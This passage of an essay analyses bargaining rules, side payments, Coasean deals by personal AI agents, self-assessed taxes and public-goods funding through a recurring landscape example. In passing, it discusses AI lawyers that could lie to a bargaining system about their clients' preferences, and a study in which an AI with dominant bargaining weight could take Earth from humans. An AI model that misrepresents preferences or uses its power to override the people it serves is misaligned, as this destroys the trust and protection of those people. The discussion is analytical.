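A party that knew the numbers could choose the rule that suited it. If disagreement would leave everyone with nothing, the two who care would prefer Nash, but they would want Kalai-Smorodinsky if only the valley were at stake. Nalebuff (2019) describes a real negotiation in which two companies could disagree about what was fair. One was 2,000 times larger than the other and could buy ingredients much more cheaply, and they had to decide how to split the $5 million this would save. Nalebuff observes that when different perspectives lead to different outcomes,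 each side will pick the one that favors it.

AI delegates could also fail to reach any agreement if each insisted on its own rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early AIs with general abilities might make incompatible demands in high-stakes negotiations, because intelligence doesn't necessarily make them good at bargaining. It explores strategies for AIs that can inspect each other's code.

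### The landscape with side payments

Side payments remove the need for a lottery. Keeping the landscape gives the ten parties 230 units of utility in total, compared with 220 for converting it. If they would all be equally well off at the disagreement point, both rules give each of them 23. The two who care about the landscape each hand over 12 of their 20 units, and each of the other eight receives 3.

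| | Resources | Value of the landscape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two who care | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Each of the other eight | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The result is the same whether failed talks would mean conversion, a ruined valley or nothing for anyone, because each of these outcomes would leave all ten equally well off. But if failed talks would leave the landscape intact, the two who care about it would already have 35 units each and no reason to pay, so the result still depends on who starts with the legal right to decide. If only one party cared about the landscape, keeping it would be worth less in total than converting it, so the ten would convert it and have 22 units each.

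*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains why the two rules agree. When the parties all value some resource linearly and have enough of it to pay for any change, both rules select the outcome with the largest total surplus and split that surplus equally. In the essay's example, there are 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Bob should cash in all the tokens and give Alice half of the billion dollars.

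Some readers of the essay thought this was unfair to Bob. One objected that an equal split gave no weight to his much better exchange rate, and another said Alice shouldn't expect more than the dollar she could get by cashing in all the tokens herself. The essay's author replied that they could get the billion dollars only if both agreed, and that Bob's better rate was just luck. If Bob had paid a lot for it, he should recover that cost before they divided the rest.

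The same question arises with the landscape, where the two parties' love of the view takes the place of Bob's exchange rate. Of the 12 units that each of them hands over, 8 make up for the energy that the other eight parties give up. Those 8 are easy to justify, because the other parties would otherwise lose 2 units each for a view they don't care about. The remaining 4 are a share of the profit. If the two handed over only the 8, they would have 27 units of utility each and everyone else would have 22, the same as after conversion.

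Counting the whole value of the landscape against someone's share has odd consequences. Suppose nobody could build in the valley, so the landscape was certain to survive unless the talks failed and everyone lost everything. The Nash solution would still call for 23 units each, and the two who enjoy the landscape would still give up 12 units each, although their enjoyment would take nothing from anyone else. By the same reasoning, people who like sunsets would have to compensate people who don't.

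Another tradition in political philosophy holds that resources should be divided equally, regardless of how satisfied people are. *On Environmental Justice, Part II* describes a world with two people, Adam and Ben, and 200 units of an all-purpose resource called manna. People who believe in equal division would give them 100 each, even if Adam were worse off than Ben or valued manna more. By the same reasoning, the two landscape lovers should start with the same resources as everyone else, however happy the landscape makes them. But equal division doesn't settle whether the two must compensate the eight for leaving the valley unused.

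### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Wild nature as a whole offers more scope for compromise than a single valley. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik considers two groups with opposing views on nature. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wildlife habitats. The two groups are racing to build the first AI with general abilities, and the winner will decide what happens. Each has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

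They can do better by agreeing in advance. The ecologists may care more about the variety of species than about the number of organisms, and more about large animals than about termites. The welfarists could offer to get rid of 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with the insects that matter least to the ecologists. They would keep some of every species, and could add lifelike robots or simulated animals that don't suffer. If the ecologists valued this outcome at 60% of complete victory, both groups would get 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

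Unequal odds change the terms. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. To calculate the result, Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists' utility is A, the most the ecologists can have is

E = 100 − A²/100.

The Nash solution maximises (A − 20)(E − 80). In Tomasik's table, which goes up in steps of 2, the product is largest at 34 for the welfarists and about 88 for the ecologists. The exact solution is 33⅓ and 88.9. Both groups do better than they would by racing, and the weaker group gains more points. With even odds, the same formula would give the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

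These figures depend on an assumption about what the groups would accept. The curve bends outwards because the welfarists can remove a lot of suffering before they affect anything the ecologists care much about. If the ecologists wanted nature entirely undisturbed, the first change would be as bad for them as the last, and the two groups might gain nothing by compromising. Tomasik notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was glad to know there were predators in his woods and would have been less satisfied with "robot beasties".

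Some parties may prefer to gamble on winning everything. Tomasik imagines a party for whom the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To that party, half the matter in the universe would be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would rather toss a coin for everything than accept half. Tomasik thinks such parties are rare. But a party that cared about keeping one valley intact could also prefer to gamble, if half the valley was worth less to it than an even chance of the whole.

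### Goods that serve two sides at once

Forethought calls something a *hybrid good* if it gives two parties with different values much of what each wants from the same resources. An example is a society that is both blissful and wise. If both parties have linear values and would otherwise each get half the resources, they both do better with a hybrid good that gives each more than half the value it would get from having all the resources.

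A solar collector that fitted under the grass would be a hybrid good. Suppose it kept the view and yielded half as much energy as ordinary collectors, or 1 unit for each of the ten parties. The total would be 240 units, against 230 for the untouched landscape and 220 for ordinary collectors. With side payments, each party could get 24 units.

Two groups with similar values may have fewer opportunities of this kind. Forethought borrows the phrase "narcissism of small differences" for this effect. Annie and Bob believe in different gods, and no way of worshipping both at once would satisfy either of them. But a temple to Annie's god could leave most of a forest standing for Claudia, the environmentalist. Annie and Bob could still gain from a shared good they both wanted, such as a law against noise on holy days. Their similarity becomes a problem when they want to use the same thing in incompatible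 ways.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a related result in a model where two parties who have been dividing a good as if it were one thing discover that it has two aspects, which they may value differently. If one party cares only about the first aspect and the other only about the second, the Nash solution then gives each party all of what it wants instead of half. The gain is smaller when their priorities are more alike.

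Being able to provide a hybrid good also gives a party more bargaining power. Tomasik imagines one party that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. The paperclip side is twice as powerful, so without a hybrid good it might get two-thirds of the resources. If someone designs a staple that can hold paperclips, the staple side can demand more than a third of the resources and offer to include paperclips in return. The paperclip side may then end up with fewer resources but more paperclips.

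### Equal weights and power

In the ordinary Nash solution, every party's gain counts equally. A weighted version raises each gain to a power wᵢ, so that the parties maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ.

Small differences in weight can determine what happens to an indivisible good. In the landscape example, suppose there are no side payments, the disagreement point gives everyone nothing, and each of the eight has a weight of 1. The landscape is certain to be lost if the two who care each have a weight of 0.61 or less, and certain to be kept if they each have a weight of 1.08 or more.

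Even "equal weights" is ambiguous, because a party can be a person or a system of values. If the eight people who don't care about the landscape counted as one party and the two who do care counted as another, the Nash solution would keep the landscape for certain. With one weight per person, it would keep the landscape with probability 11/13.

John wants everyone to have a say in the bargain. Supporters of giving every living person equal weight also argue that it is a simple rule people could agree on without fighting over the details. Sceptics think a few powerful people, some representing whole countries, are much more likely to negotiate a division among themselves.

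Tomasik, one of the sceptics, argues that compromises inevitably reflect power, however much people dislike this. A faction will accept a deal only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by fighting, and it will fight well if it has a lot of money, technology or political support. In the deep ecologists example, power affects the result through the disagreement point, even though the Nash formula gives both sides equal weight.

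*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines a partnership in which humans and an AI divide what they produce. As the AI's bargaining weight approaches 100%, the Nash solution approaches the division that is best for the AI among those humans would still accept. Humans would then depend for protection on their disagreement point, the outcome they would get if talks failed. If that outcome included losing Earth, they might accept even an agreement that took Earth from them.

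A faction's power can change, so timing matters too. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he wouldn't settle early for small concessions, just as a startup's founders may turn down an offer if they think the company will be worth more later. Those founders may be wrong. Groupon rejected $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later. A minority that wants to save a landscape has another reason to settle early, because greater influence won't bring the landscape back once it is gone.

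### Misreported wishes

Nash assumed that each bargainer knew the other's tastes. If the parties have to report their own, they may have reasons to lie, and the best lie depends on whether they can make side payments.

Without side payments, the two who care about the landscape gain by exaggerating how much they value it. If they claim 17 units each, and everyone gets nothing if bargaining fails, the Nash solution keeps the landscape for certain instead of with probability 11/13. With side payments, they gain by understating its value. If they claim 11 units each, the reported total for keeping it is 222, still above the 220 for converting it, and everyone appears to get 22.2. The two actually get 26.2 each, including 11.2 in resources, while the other eight get 22.2 each instead of 23. But if the two claim only 9 units each, the reported total falls to 218 and they lose the landscape.

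*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* is more hopeful and notes that a well-designed auction can reveal what people are willing to pay. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. This works well for a rare coin, which only one person can take home, but it is harder to apply to a view, because people who didn't bid would enjoy it too.

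Kosoy has suggested giving each person an AI lawyer that would enter the best possible input into the bargaining system on their behalf. People would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and nobody would gain by negotiating better than their neighbours. But the lawyers might still lie to the system, so the result could fall short of the ideal bargain.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that the lawyers would have an incentive to lie about their clients' preferences. Suppose the disagreement point is everyone's death. A lawyer could falsely claim that its client would rather die than accept certain outcomes, which would rule those outcomes out. If the others gave way, its client would get something better. If too many lawyers did this, no acceptable agreement would be left. Each lawyer would weigh its client's gain against a slightly higher chance of failure, so the chance that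 everyone died could not be zero. A milder disagreement point would make failure less terrible, but the lawyers would then take more risks and reach agreement less often.

Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and listed some alternatives. An AI might learn what people want by examining digital copies of their minds, or what they did before they had any reason to mislead it. It might use perfect lie detectors, if those could also catch people who deceive themselves, or start from assumptions about human values that ruled out the most blatant lies. Better rules for the negotiation might also help, but many known methods for encouraging honesty rely on money, which may not be available in a bargain over everything.

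### Threats against something a party cherishes

Telling the truth about what one values can also invite threats. Suppose the law protects the landscape, so that if the talks fail, the two parties who care about it have 35 units each and the other eight have 20 each. Now suppose the eight can credibly threaten to burn it, though doing so would gain them nothing. Failure would then leave everyone with 20 units. With side payments, both bargaining rules would give each party 23 units, so the two would each hand over 12 units to keep a landscape they would have kept anyway without the threat.

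Forethought gives a similar example. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she may then use for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples, even if nobody carried out a threat.

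A threat to cause harm as leverage differs from a plan that harms someone as a side effect. The eight want to convert the landscape for its energy and would do so even if the other two had never heard of it, but they would burn it only to put pressure on the two. A rule that ignored threats would need a way to distinguish these cases, and the delegates of the eight would have every reason to claim that their clients wanted the fire for its own sake.

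Many standard bargaining rules don't make this distinction. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* treats several of them, including Nash's, as special cases of one another. The payoffs depend on imagined contests between coalitions, in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other side's. An action that lowers one side's utility by 1 and the other's by 3 improves the first side's position by 2, so a side benefits from being able to hurt others at little loss to itself. People who love something fragile, such as a landscape, are easy to hurt in this way, because destroying it usually takes much less from the destroyer than from them.

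Binding contracts are only a partial answer, because a delegate that can commit to a deal may also be able to commit to a threat. A legal system could forbid extortion, but Forethought is unsure whether all the groups would agree to a system that reliably prevented it, or whether such a system would last.

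## AI agents that put a price on shared goods

A single bargain over everything requires all the parties to settle all their disagreements at once. They could instead settle each disagreement separately, by payment. People rarely do this now because finding everyone affected and agreeing terms with them usually takes more effort than the deal is worth. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI agents could do this work for almost nothing. The idea builds on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase.

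### Coase's argument

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, starts from the observation that preventing harm to one party harms the other. In a London case of 1879, a doctor had built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen and found that the noise of the machinery stopped him from listening to his patients' chests. Stopping the machinery, however, would harm the confectioner. The court sided with the doctor, but Coase points out that the confectioner could still have paid him to put up with the noise, if running the machines was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor. If the court had ruled the other way, the doctor could have paid the confectioner to stop the machinery.

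Coase also gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land, where adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, so he gives up $3 by keeping the third. He has the same reason to keep or sell the animal under either rule, so the rule only affects which of the two men is richer.

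This result, which economists call the Coase theorem, has two main conditions. The law must clearly define who has the right to do what, since nobody can sell a right that may not be theirs, and bargaining must cost nothing. Coase called the second condition very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If these *transaction costs* exceed the gains from a deal, the right stays with whoever the law first gave it to. Coase thought government regulation might work better than bargaining when smoke affects a vast number of people.

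### The landscape at a price

Suppose conversion will go ahead in the landscape example unless someone pays to stop it. The eight who don't care about the view would each gain 2 units from conversion, so they want at least 16 in total to give it up. The two who each value the view at 15 must therefore pay at least 8 each. That leaves each of them with 20 + 15 − 8 = 27, compared with 22 after conversion. Each would pay up to 13, so the total price will be between 16 and 26.

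Now suppose the landscape will stay unless the two agree to give it up. They have 35 units each and would have 22 after conversion, so they want at least 13 each, or 26 in total. The eight would gain only 16 from conversion and can't offer more than that, so there is no deal and the landscape stays.

| Starting position | Each of the two | Each of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion is the default, and the two pay the lowest price | 27 | 22 |
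| Conversion is the default, and the two pay the highest price | 22 | 23.25 |
| Preservation is the default | 35 | 20 |

The landscape survives in every row, as expected from Coase's argument, but starting with the right to it is worth between 8 and 13 units to either side.

The prediction fails if the two are poor. Suppose they have only 6 units each, though the view still means as much to them. If conversion is the default, they can offer at most 12 units and the eight want 16, so the landscape is lost. If preservation is the default, the landscape stays and the two pay nothing. The default therefore decides what happens to the valley, even though bargaining is free. A business in this position could borrow against its future profits, but people who simply love a view earn nothing from it to repay a loan.

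Even parties with average wealth could run out of money if they cared about several places. Suppose there are three such valleys, all of which will be converted by default, and the two parties value each view at 15. At the lowest price, saving two valleys costs each party 16 of its 20 units. Converting the third would bring each party 2 more, for a total of 6, but each would need 8 to save it.

### Personal agents

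Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows them well enough to tell, for instance, that they will tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. If a child on the street has asthma, the parents' agent can charge diesel trucks more to drive past. A delivery company's agent then compares the fee with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents can drop their prices to clear the road for her.

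Economists who study markets also expect agents to reduce transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents in consumer markets could search, negotiate and write contracts far more cheaply than people can. They think this could make it practical to use some market designs that have so far worked mainly in theory, such as matching systems in which every participant must rank thousands of options. But they don't think efficiency is guaranteed. When AI makes tailored job applications easy to write, for example, employers may receive so many that they have a harder time finding the right candidate.

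Making negotiation easier would help only if the difficulty of negotiating was what prevented deals. A deal in Manhattan suggests that it often isn't the main obstacle. According to The New York Times' *How Much Is a View Worth in Manhattan?*, a developer planned a 145-foot block of flats in 2016 that would have darkened most of the windows of a neighbouring loft building and blocked its view of the Empire State Building. The loft owners paid him $11 million not to build it. They made their first approach within about a week, and the deal took a few months. Owners on lower floors paid less than those above them, and those on the lowest floors paid nothing. One owner didn't have enough cash and borrowed from a neighbour.

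The Real Deal's *What rich people in NYC will pay to keep their view* (2019) calculates that the owners paid over $560 per square foot for the right to build. A city study of a nearby district had found prices between $200 and $400. The contract also bars the developer from putting phone masts on his roof or holding more than 12 events a year there. The owners recovered some of what they paid through property values, since the agent who later sold an eighth-floor flat for $9.75 million said she could never have got that price with a tower next door.

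This was an easy case for Coase's argument, with one seller and only 11 flats, but such deals are rare. The New York Times searched five years of records and found one similar purchase, for $3.25 million. A property lawyer told the paper it would have been much harder to raise $10 million from the owners of $500,000 flats. AI agents could have shortened the haggling, but those owners would still have had to find the money. The people who might have lived in the new tower had no part in the deal, although Krier's agents might have included them.

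Some people may also dislike settling things this way. One reader of Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute commented that much of this world of prices is already possible, and "humans *hate* it".

### The ugly building

Krier's main example of a shared good is the character of a neighbourhood. A developer wants to put up an ugly building among people's homes. Today the outcome depends on who has more influence over the planning authority. In Krier's version every homeowner must agree, and the developer's agent looks for a price they would all accept.

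This lets each homeowner become a *hold-out*, someone who withholds a needed consent to get a higher price. Krier's solution is a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer.

Krier claims that members of the club would do best to be honest about their minimums. Asking for too much might prevent a deal, and since everyone would receive a "common clearing price", overstating a minimum wouldn't increase a member's own payment. Whether this is right depends on how the software turns minimums into payments, which Krier doesn't explain.

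Suppose there are ten homeowners, and the building would bother each of them by 5 units. The site is worth between 0 and 100 units to the developer, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the actual value. If everyone is honest, the club asks for 50 and has a 50% chance of a deal.

The simplest rule would pay each homeowner what they ask for. Someone who honestly asks for 5 gains nothing from a deal, because the payment only makes up for the harm from the building. If the other nine are honest, the tenth does best by asking for 30, which lowers the chance of a deal to 25% but brings a profit of 25 if it succeeds. When all ten reason like this, each asks for about 9.5, for a total of about 95, and the chance of a deal is below 5%. With a hundred homeowners and the same total harm, the chance would be about 0.5%.

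A rule closer to Krier's description would pay everyone the same amount, set high enough to satisfy the most demanding member. But then anyone can raise the price for the whole club by asking for more. In this example each homeowner would want a price of 7.5, which reduces the chance of a deal to 25%. The rule works even worse when homeowners differ. If nine would accept 2 units and one needs 20, the building does 38 units of harm, but the club has to ask for 20 × 10 = 200, which the developer would never pay.

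An agent does best by answering honestly if nobody's answer can affect the price. The developer could name a total, the club could divide it in proportions fixed beforehand, and each homeowner's agent could say yes or no. Lying about the homeowner's minimum could only make the agent reject a good offer or accept a bad one. But with equal shares, the homeowner who needs 20 would still turn down any total below 200.

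Better software can't fully solve this problem. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person knows only their own stake and one person's stake reveals nothing about another's. They prove that, under very mild conditions, the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile project falls to zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile. The result still holds for agents that can exchange messages instantly, because they can still gain by withholding information.

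AI agents may even be better than people at holding out. Shahidi and colleagues note that bargaining models usually assume impatience because human time is scarce, but an AI agent can keep many negotiations going for as long as someone pays for the computing power.

The effect on a minority depends on who needs whose consent. If a developer needs everyone's agreement to spoil a view, one homeowner who loves the view, or pretends to, can stop the project. If the people who love the view have to buy out the developer, each of them has a reason to understate how much they care and leave the others to pay.

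Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, suggests dividing the right between the two sides. In the paper's example, a factory pollutes a town. Residents exaggerate the harm if the factory needs their permission, and understate it if they have to pay the factory to stop. Suppose instead that the factory may run at up to 40% of capacity and needs the residents' consent for anything more. The residents may end up either selling permission or buying cleaner air, so their reasons to exaggerate and to understate the harm can cancel out. Where no division of the right achieves this, Neeman proposes compulsory arbitration with a small amount of coercion. A valley may be harder to divide than factory capacity, because solar collectors on 40% of it might ruin the view completely, but the starting right could instead be a 40% chance of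 converting the valley.

Other economists also accept some coercion. Kominers and Weyl (2012), in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, point out that no method can eliminate hold-outs while fully respecting every seller's rights, but forced sales to the government can encourage wasteful and unfair projects. As a compromise, Kominers and Weyl (2011), in *Concordance Among Holdouts*, would guarantee each owner compensation of at least the best estimate of their loss that can be made from other people's information. This protects people with ordinary tastes better than people with unusual ones. If nobody else can tell the homeowner who needs 20 units from the nine who would accept 2, the estimate of that homeowner's loss may be close to 2.

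### A tax on high asking prices

To discourage absurd prices, Krier proposes that homeowners regularly pay a percentage of whatever value they claim. Someone who says their house is worth $10 million in order to block a development would owe tax on $10 million.

The idea comes from the economist Arnold Harberger. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) recommends a version in which owners pay tax on a price they set themselves and must sell to anyone who offers that price. The duty to sell matters as much as the tax. Posner explains in a blog post of the same title that you could save tax by valuing your house at 1 cent, but then someone would buy it for that amount. *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* argues more generally that such a scheme must "bite both ways", discouraging valuations that are too low as well as too high.

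Krier mentions only the tax. The club's offer could partly replace the duty to sell, since members who name too low a price may have to accept that price. But if they owe tax every year and a developer rarely turns up, most of them will risk naming a low price.

According to Posner and Weyl's later book, *Radical Markets*, owners will set honest prices if the tax rate equals the chance that someone who values the property more will come along within the year. Suppose both are 2.5%. Adding $100 to an honest price costs the owner $2.50 more in tax and gives a 2.5% chance of receiving another $100, which is also worth $2.50, so the owner gains nothing by exaggerating. If the tax rate were lower than the chance of a sale, the owner would gain by asking for more.

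Taxing asking prices has some experimental support. The Mercatus Center describes laboratory experiments in which a buyer needed four properties. In one version, the sellers declared their prices and paid tax according to a formula, and the buyer got all four if the prices added up to no more than the project was worth to her. This policy was very successful at bringing the properties together, though the participants had no personal attachment to the properties, as they might to a home they grew up in.

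A tax on asking prices falls on people who sincerely value a good as well as on those who bluff. If the two who love the landscape hold the right to it and each honestly declare a minimum of 13 units, a 2.5% tax costs each of them 0.325 units a year. After 40 years, each will have paid 13 units to keep it. Someone who couldn't afford the tax would have to declare a lower price and risk losing the landscape.

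Fennell raises a further difficulty in the *University of Chicago Law Review*. She argues that Posner and Weyl's tax is unworkable as they conceive it, because a home's value to its owner depends heavily on whether the house next door stays or is replaced by a factory. An owner who names one price for a house with a view has to guess what the neighbours will sell.

Krier's other, more drastic safeguard would require any group that vetoes a project to reimburse everyone who loses by the veto. This would take account of people who are easy to overlook, such as those who pay higher rents because nobody builds. But in the landscape example, the two who refuse to sell would have to pay 16 units to the other eight, which is the least they would pay to keep the landscape if conversion were the default. They would therefore lose the right to keep it without paying.

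### Who starts with the right

Krier calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality" and would start from existing law, which democratic politics could then change.

Existing law may not help people who love views. Coase quotes an English judge who refused in 1752 to stop a building that would block someone's view, because if blocking a view were a nuisance "there could be no great towns". The loft owners in Manhattan had to buy their view. Voting on the starting rights might not help a minority either. In the landscape example, the eight would vote to make conversion the default, because they would then have at least 22 units each instead of 20. The two could then save the valley only if they had enough money.

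As one remedy, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that each person's AI agent get an equal budget of a special currency, which it could use to bid for shared resources. They base this on an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which aims for a result where no one prefers another person's bundle, counting leftover money as part of the bundle. Equal budgets would help the two with only 6 units each, but not someone who wanted to save three valleys. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people with more capable agents may get better deals. To address unequal agents, Krier proposes a publicly funded basic agent for those who can't afford one, much like a public defender.

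The default can affect the outcome even when everyone is equally rich, because people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it (the *endowment effect*). Suppose each of the two would pay 7 units to save the landscape but would want 13 to give it up. If conversion is the default, they offer 14 in total, less than the 16 the others want, and the landscape is lost. If preservation is the default, they ask for 26, more than the others will pay, and the landscape is kept.

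Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for this effect or represent their owners as they are. Agents that corrected for it would also have to decide whether 7 or 13 is the mistake, and the example gives no basis for deciding. Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) describes the tax on declared prices as an attempt to make people who think in terms of the price they would demand accept the price they would pay. If this worked on the two landscape lovers, they would each declare 7, and the other eight could then buy the landscape for 14.

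### Votes for some goods, no price for others

Krier proposes that agents switch between economic negotiation, for matters such as delivery routes, and democratic negotiation, in which everyone's vote counts equally, regardless of wealth. Krier assigns "community values like neighborhood character" to democratic negotiation, yet describes the negotiation over the ugly building as one about neighbourhood character and has it settled by price.

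The choice between the two methods can decide what happens to a shared good. The two who love the landscape can save it under a price system if they have enough money or start with the right, but they lose an equal vote. If six of the ten instead value the landscape at only 3 units each, a vote keeps it and a price system leads to conversion. So someone has to choose the method, and the parties won't be neutral. If preservation is the default, the eight would prefer a vote, since it would give them 2 units each that they couldn't get by bargaining. If conversion is the default, the eight would do at least as well by inviting bids.

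Krier also excludes some things from bargaining. The system can price diesel fumes, noise or a blocked view, but not an easy recipe for a nuclear weapon or a devastating pathogen. Someone who can threaten a whole civilisation is using coercion, which the state has to forbid. The state must also enforce the agents' contracts, but nobody can enforce a contract against the state itself, a problem Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Krier hopes that automated audits and public records of every deal would make it harder for a government to break its promises.

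This limit protects people from violence, but it doesn't protect things merely because they are unique or because some people would refuse any payment for them. It would clearly forbid taking Earth apart while people lived there. If everyone had moved away willingly, a party that still wanted the planet left alone might have to own it or outbid those who wanted to use it.

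## Taxes and contracts for goods that many people value a little

Suppose everyone has left Earth, and its owner will spare it for $1 billion. A billion people in other galaxies would each give $5 to see it survive. Together they value it at five times the price, but each can reason that their own $5 will almost never make the difference. If the others raise enough, Earth survives anyway, and if they fall well short, one more contribution won't save it. *Free-riding* means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. If everyone does this, nobody pays and Earth doesn't survive.

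The economist Milton Friedman described the same problem in private charity in 1962. In a passage that Forethought quotes, he writes that he benefits equally from the relief of poverty whether he or someone else pays for it. He thought people might all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did". Some public goods have a partial solution. For example, lighthouses may once have covered their costs through harbour fees, because the ships that entered the harbour benefited most. But nobody can collect a similar fee from people who simply want Earth to exist.

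### Ten billion people and 100 trillion dollars

The model from Forethought's essay on moral public goods, in which people divide their money between comforts and copies of themselves, also shows how much coordination could matter. With its third term included, each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + 5 × 10⁻¹² g,

where x is spending on comforts, y is spending on copies, and g is what everyone together spends on "consensium". Consensium is the essay's name for whatever best satisfies the values people share, perhaps new civilisations full of flourishing people. Ten billion people have $10,000 each, or $100 trillion in total.

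A dollar spent on copies gives the buyer 0.025 units of utility. A dollar spent on consensium gives the buyer only 5 × 10⁻¹², which is 5 billion times less, but it gives the same benefit to all 10 billion people. The total is 0.05, twice what the copies would provide. People acting alone ignore the benefit to others, so each spends $400 on comforts, $9,600 on copies and nothing on consensium.

Now suppose they make a binding agreement that everyone will match whatever each person gives. Giving $1 then produces $10 billion worth of consensium, which adds 0.05 to the giver's utility. This is more than a dollar spent on copies adds. The next dollar of comforts adds 1/(2√x), where x is the number of dollars already spent on them, and this falls to 0.05 when x reaches 100. Each person therefore spends $100 on comforts and gives the remaining $9,900. Everyone's utility rises from 260 to 505, even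 though they are all as selfish as before.

| | Comforts | Copies | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people act separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people coordinate | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

A dictator with these tastes would buy no consensium either, because there would be nobody else to match the spending. Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed, provided people can coordinate. It is unsure how strongly people will prefer their private projects to consensium, but finds a ratio of a few thousand or a few million to one quite plausible, and a few billion to one somewhat plausible.

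### How many supporters a good needs

The model assumes that everyone values consensium. If only S people value a good, and they all match one another's contributions, a dollar from each buys S dollars' worth. They will prefer it to copies only if

S × 5 × 10⁻¹² > 0.025,

which means that S must be more than 5 billion.

A good that a tenth of the population values has 1 billion supporters. Even if they cooperate perfectly, each dollar they give returns 0.005 in utility, a fifth of what they would get from copies, so they give nothing. Funding jumps at the threshold, with a good that has 4.9 billion supporters getting nothing and one that has 5.1 billion getting about $49 trillion from its supporters alone.

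Caring more than five times as much about the good would help the minority, as would having more than five times as many supporters. The threshold depends on the number of supporters rather than their share of the population, so a tenth of 100 billion people would be enough. Making everyone richer wouldn't help, since the minority would spend the extra money on copies.

A small group can fund a good that it values highly. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to copies, 0.01 if it benefits the nation and 0.0001 if it goes to consensium. One billion of the world's 10 billion people share this nationalism. If they each give a unit to the nation, the nationalist gains 10 million in value. If everyone in the world gives a unit to consensium, the nationalist gains only 1 million. The nationalists would therefore fund their nation and contribute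 nothing to the good that everybody values.

The 5-billion threshold is a form of Samuelson's test, since it is the point at which the good's total value to its supporters covers its cost. A good below the threshold fails because its supporters would rather have something else, and better coordination would not change that. The outlook is better for something like Earth, because there is only one Earth and sparing it has a fixed cost, whereas people can always buy more consensium at a dollar a unit. If sparing Earth cost $10 billion, a billion supporters willing to pay $20 each could easily cover it, provided they could prevent free-riding.

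### Other kinds of preferences

The results depend on how people value additional resources. Suppose 100 people have $10,000 in total, and each gets √x from spending x dollars privately and 0.01g from g dollars spent on a shared good. If they act separately, each has $100, and the last dollar of private spending is worth 0.05 to them, more than the 0.01 they would get from giving it, so nobody gives anything. A dictator with all $10,000 would spend $2,500 privately and $7,500 on the shared good, because the value of an extra private dollar falls faster when one person does all the spending. If the 100 people coordinate, they give $9,975.

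Forethought finds the same order for several kinds of diminishing returns, with coordinated groups giving the most to the shared good, dictators less, and uncoordinated groups the least. But a dictator can give the most if private wants have a fixed limit. Suppose each person wants exactly $1 of private goods and values each dollar of the shared good at 0.005. A dictator spends $1 privately and gives the other $9,999. A hundred coordinated people give $9,900, because each spends $1 privately before giving. Even when all hundred contribute a dollar together, the resulting $100 is worth only 0.5 to each of them.

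Some people may also spend a fixed fraction of their budget on moral goods, whatever those goods cost. Forethought thinks this matches how people behave today, since they rarely give much more after learning that a charity is extremely effective. These people would not spend more on a shared good when coordination makes it cheaper. But a small minority could fund more of what it values if its members spent this way. If a tenth of 10 billion people each put 5% of their $10,000 into protecting wild places, those places would get $500 billion, whereas a good with the same number of supporters gets nothing in the main model.

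### Contracts that depend on other people signing

An *assurance contract* commits people to pay for something only if enough others also agree to pay. This works well for the two parties who love the view in the landscape example. If conversion is the default, neither would pay the lowest price of 16 units alone, because doing so would leave it with 20 + 15 − 16 = 19 units, compared with 22 after conversion. But each would pay 8 if the other did too. Neither can free-ride, because the deal fails if either one refuses.

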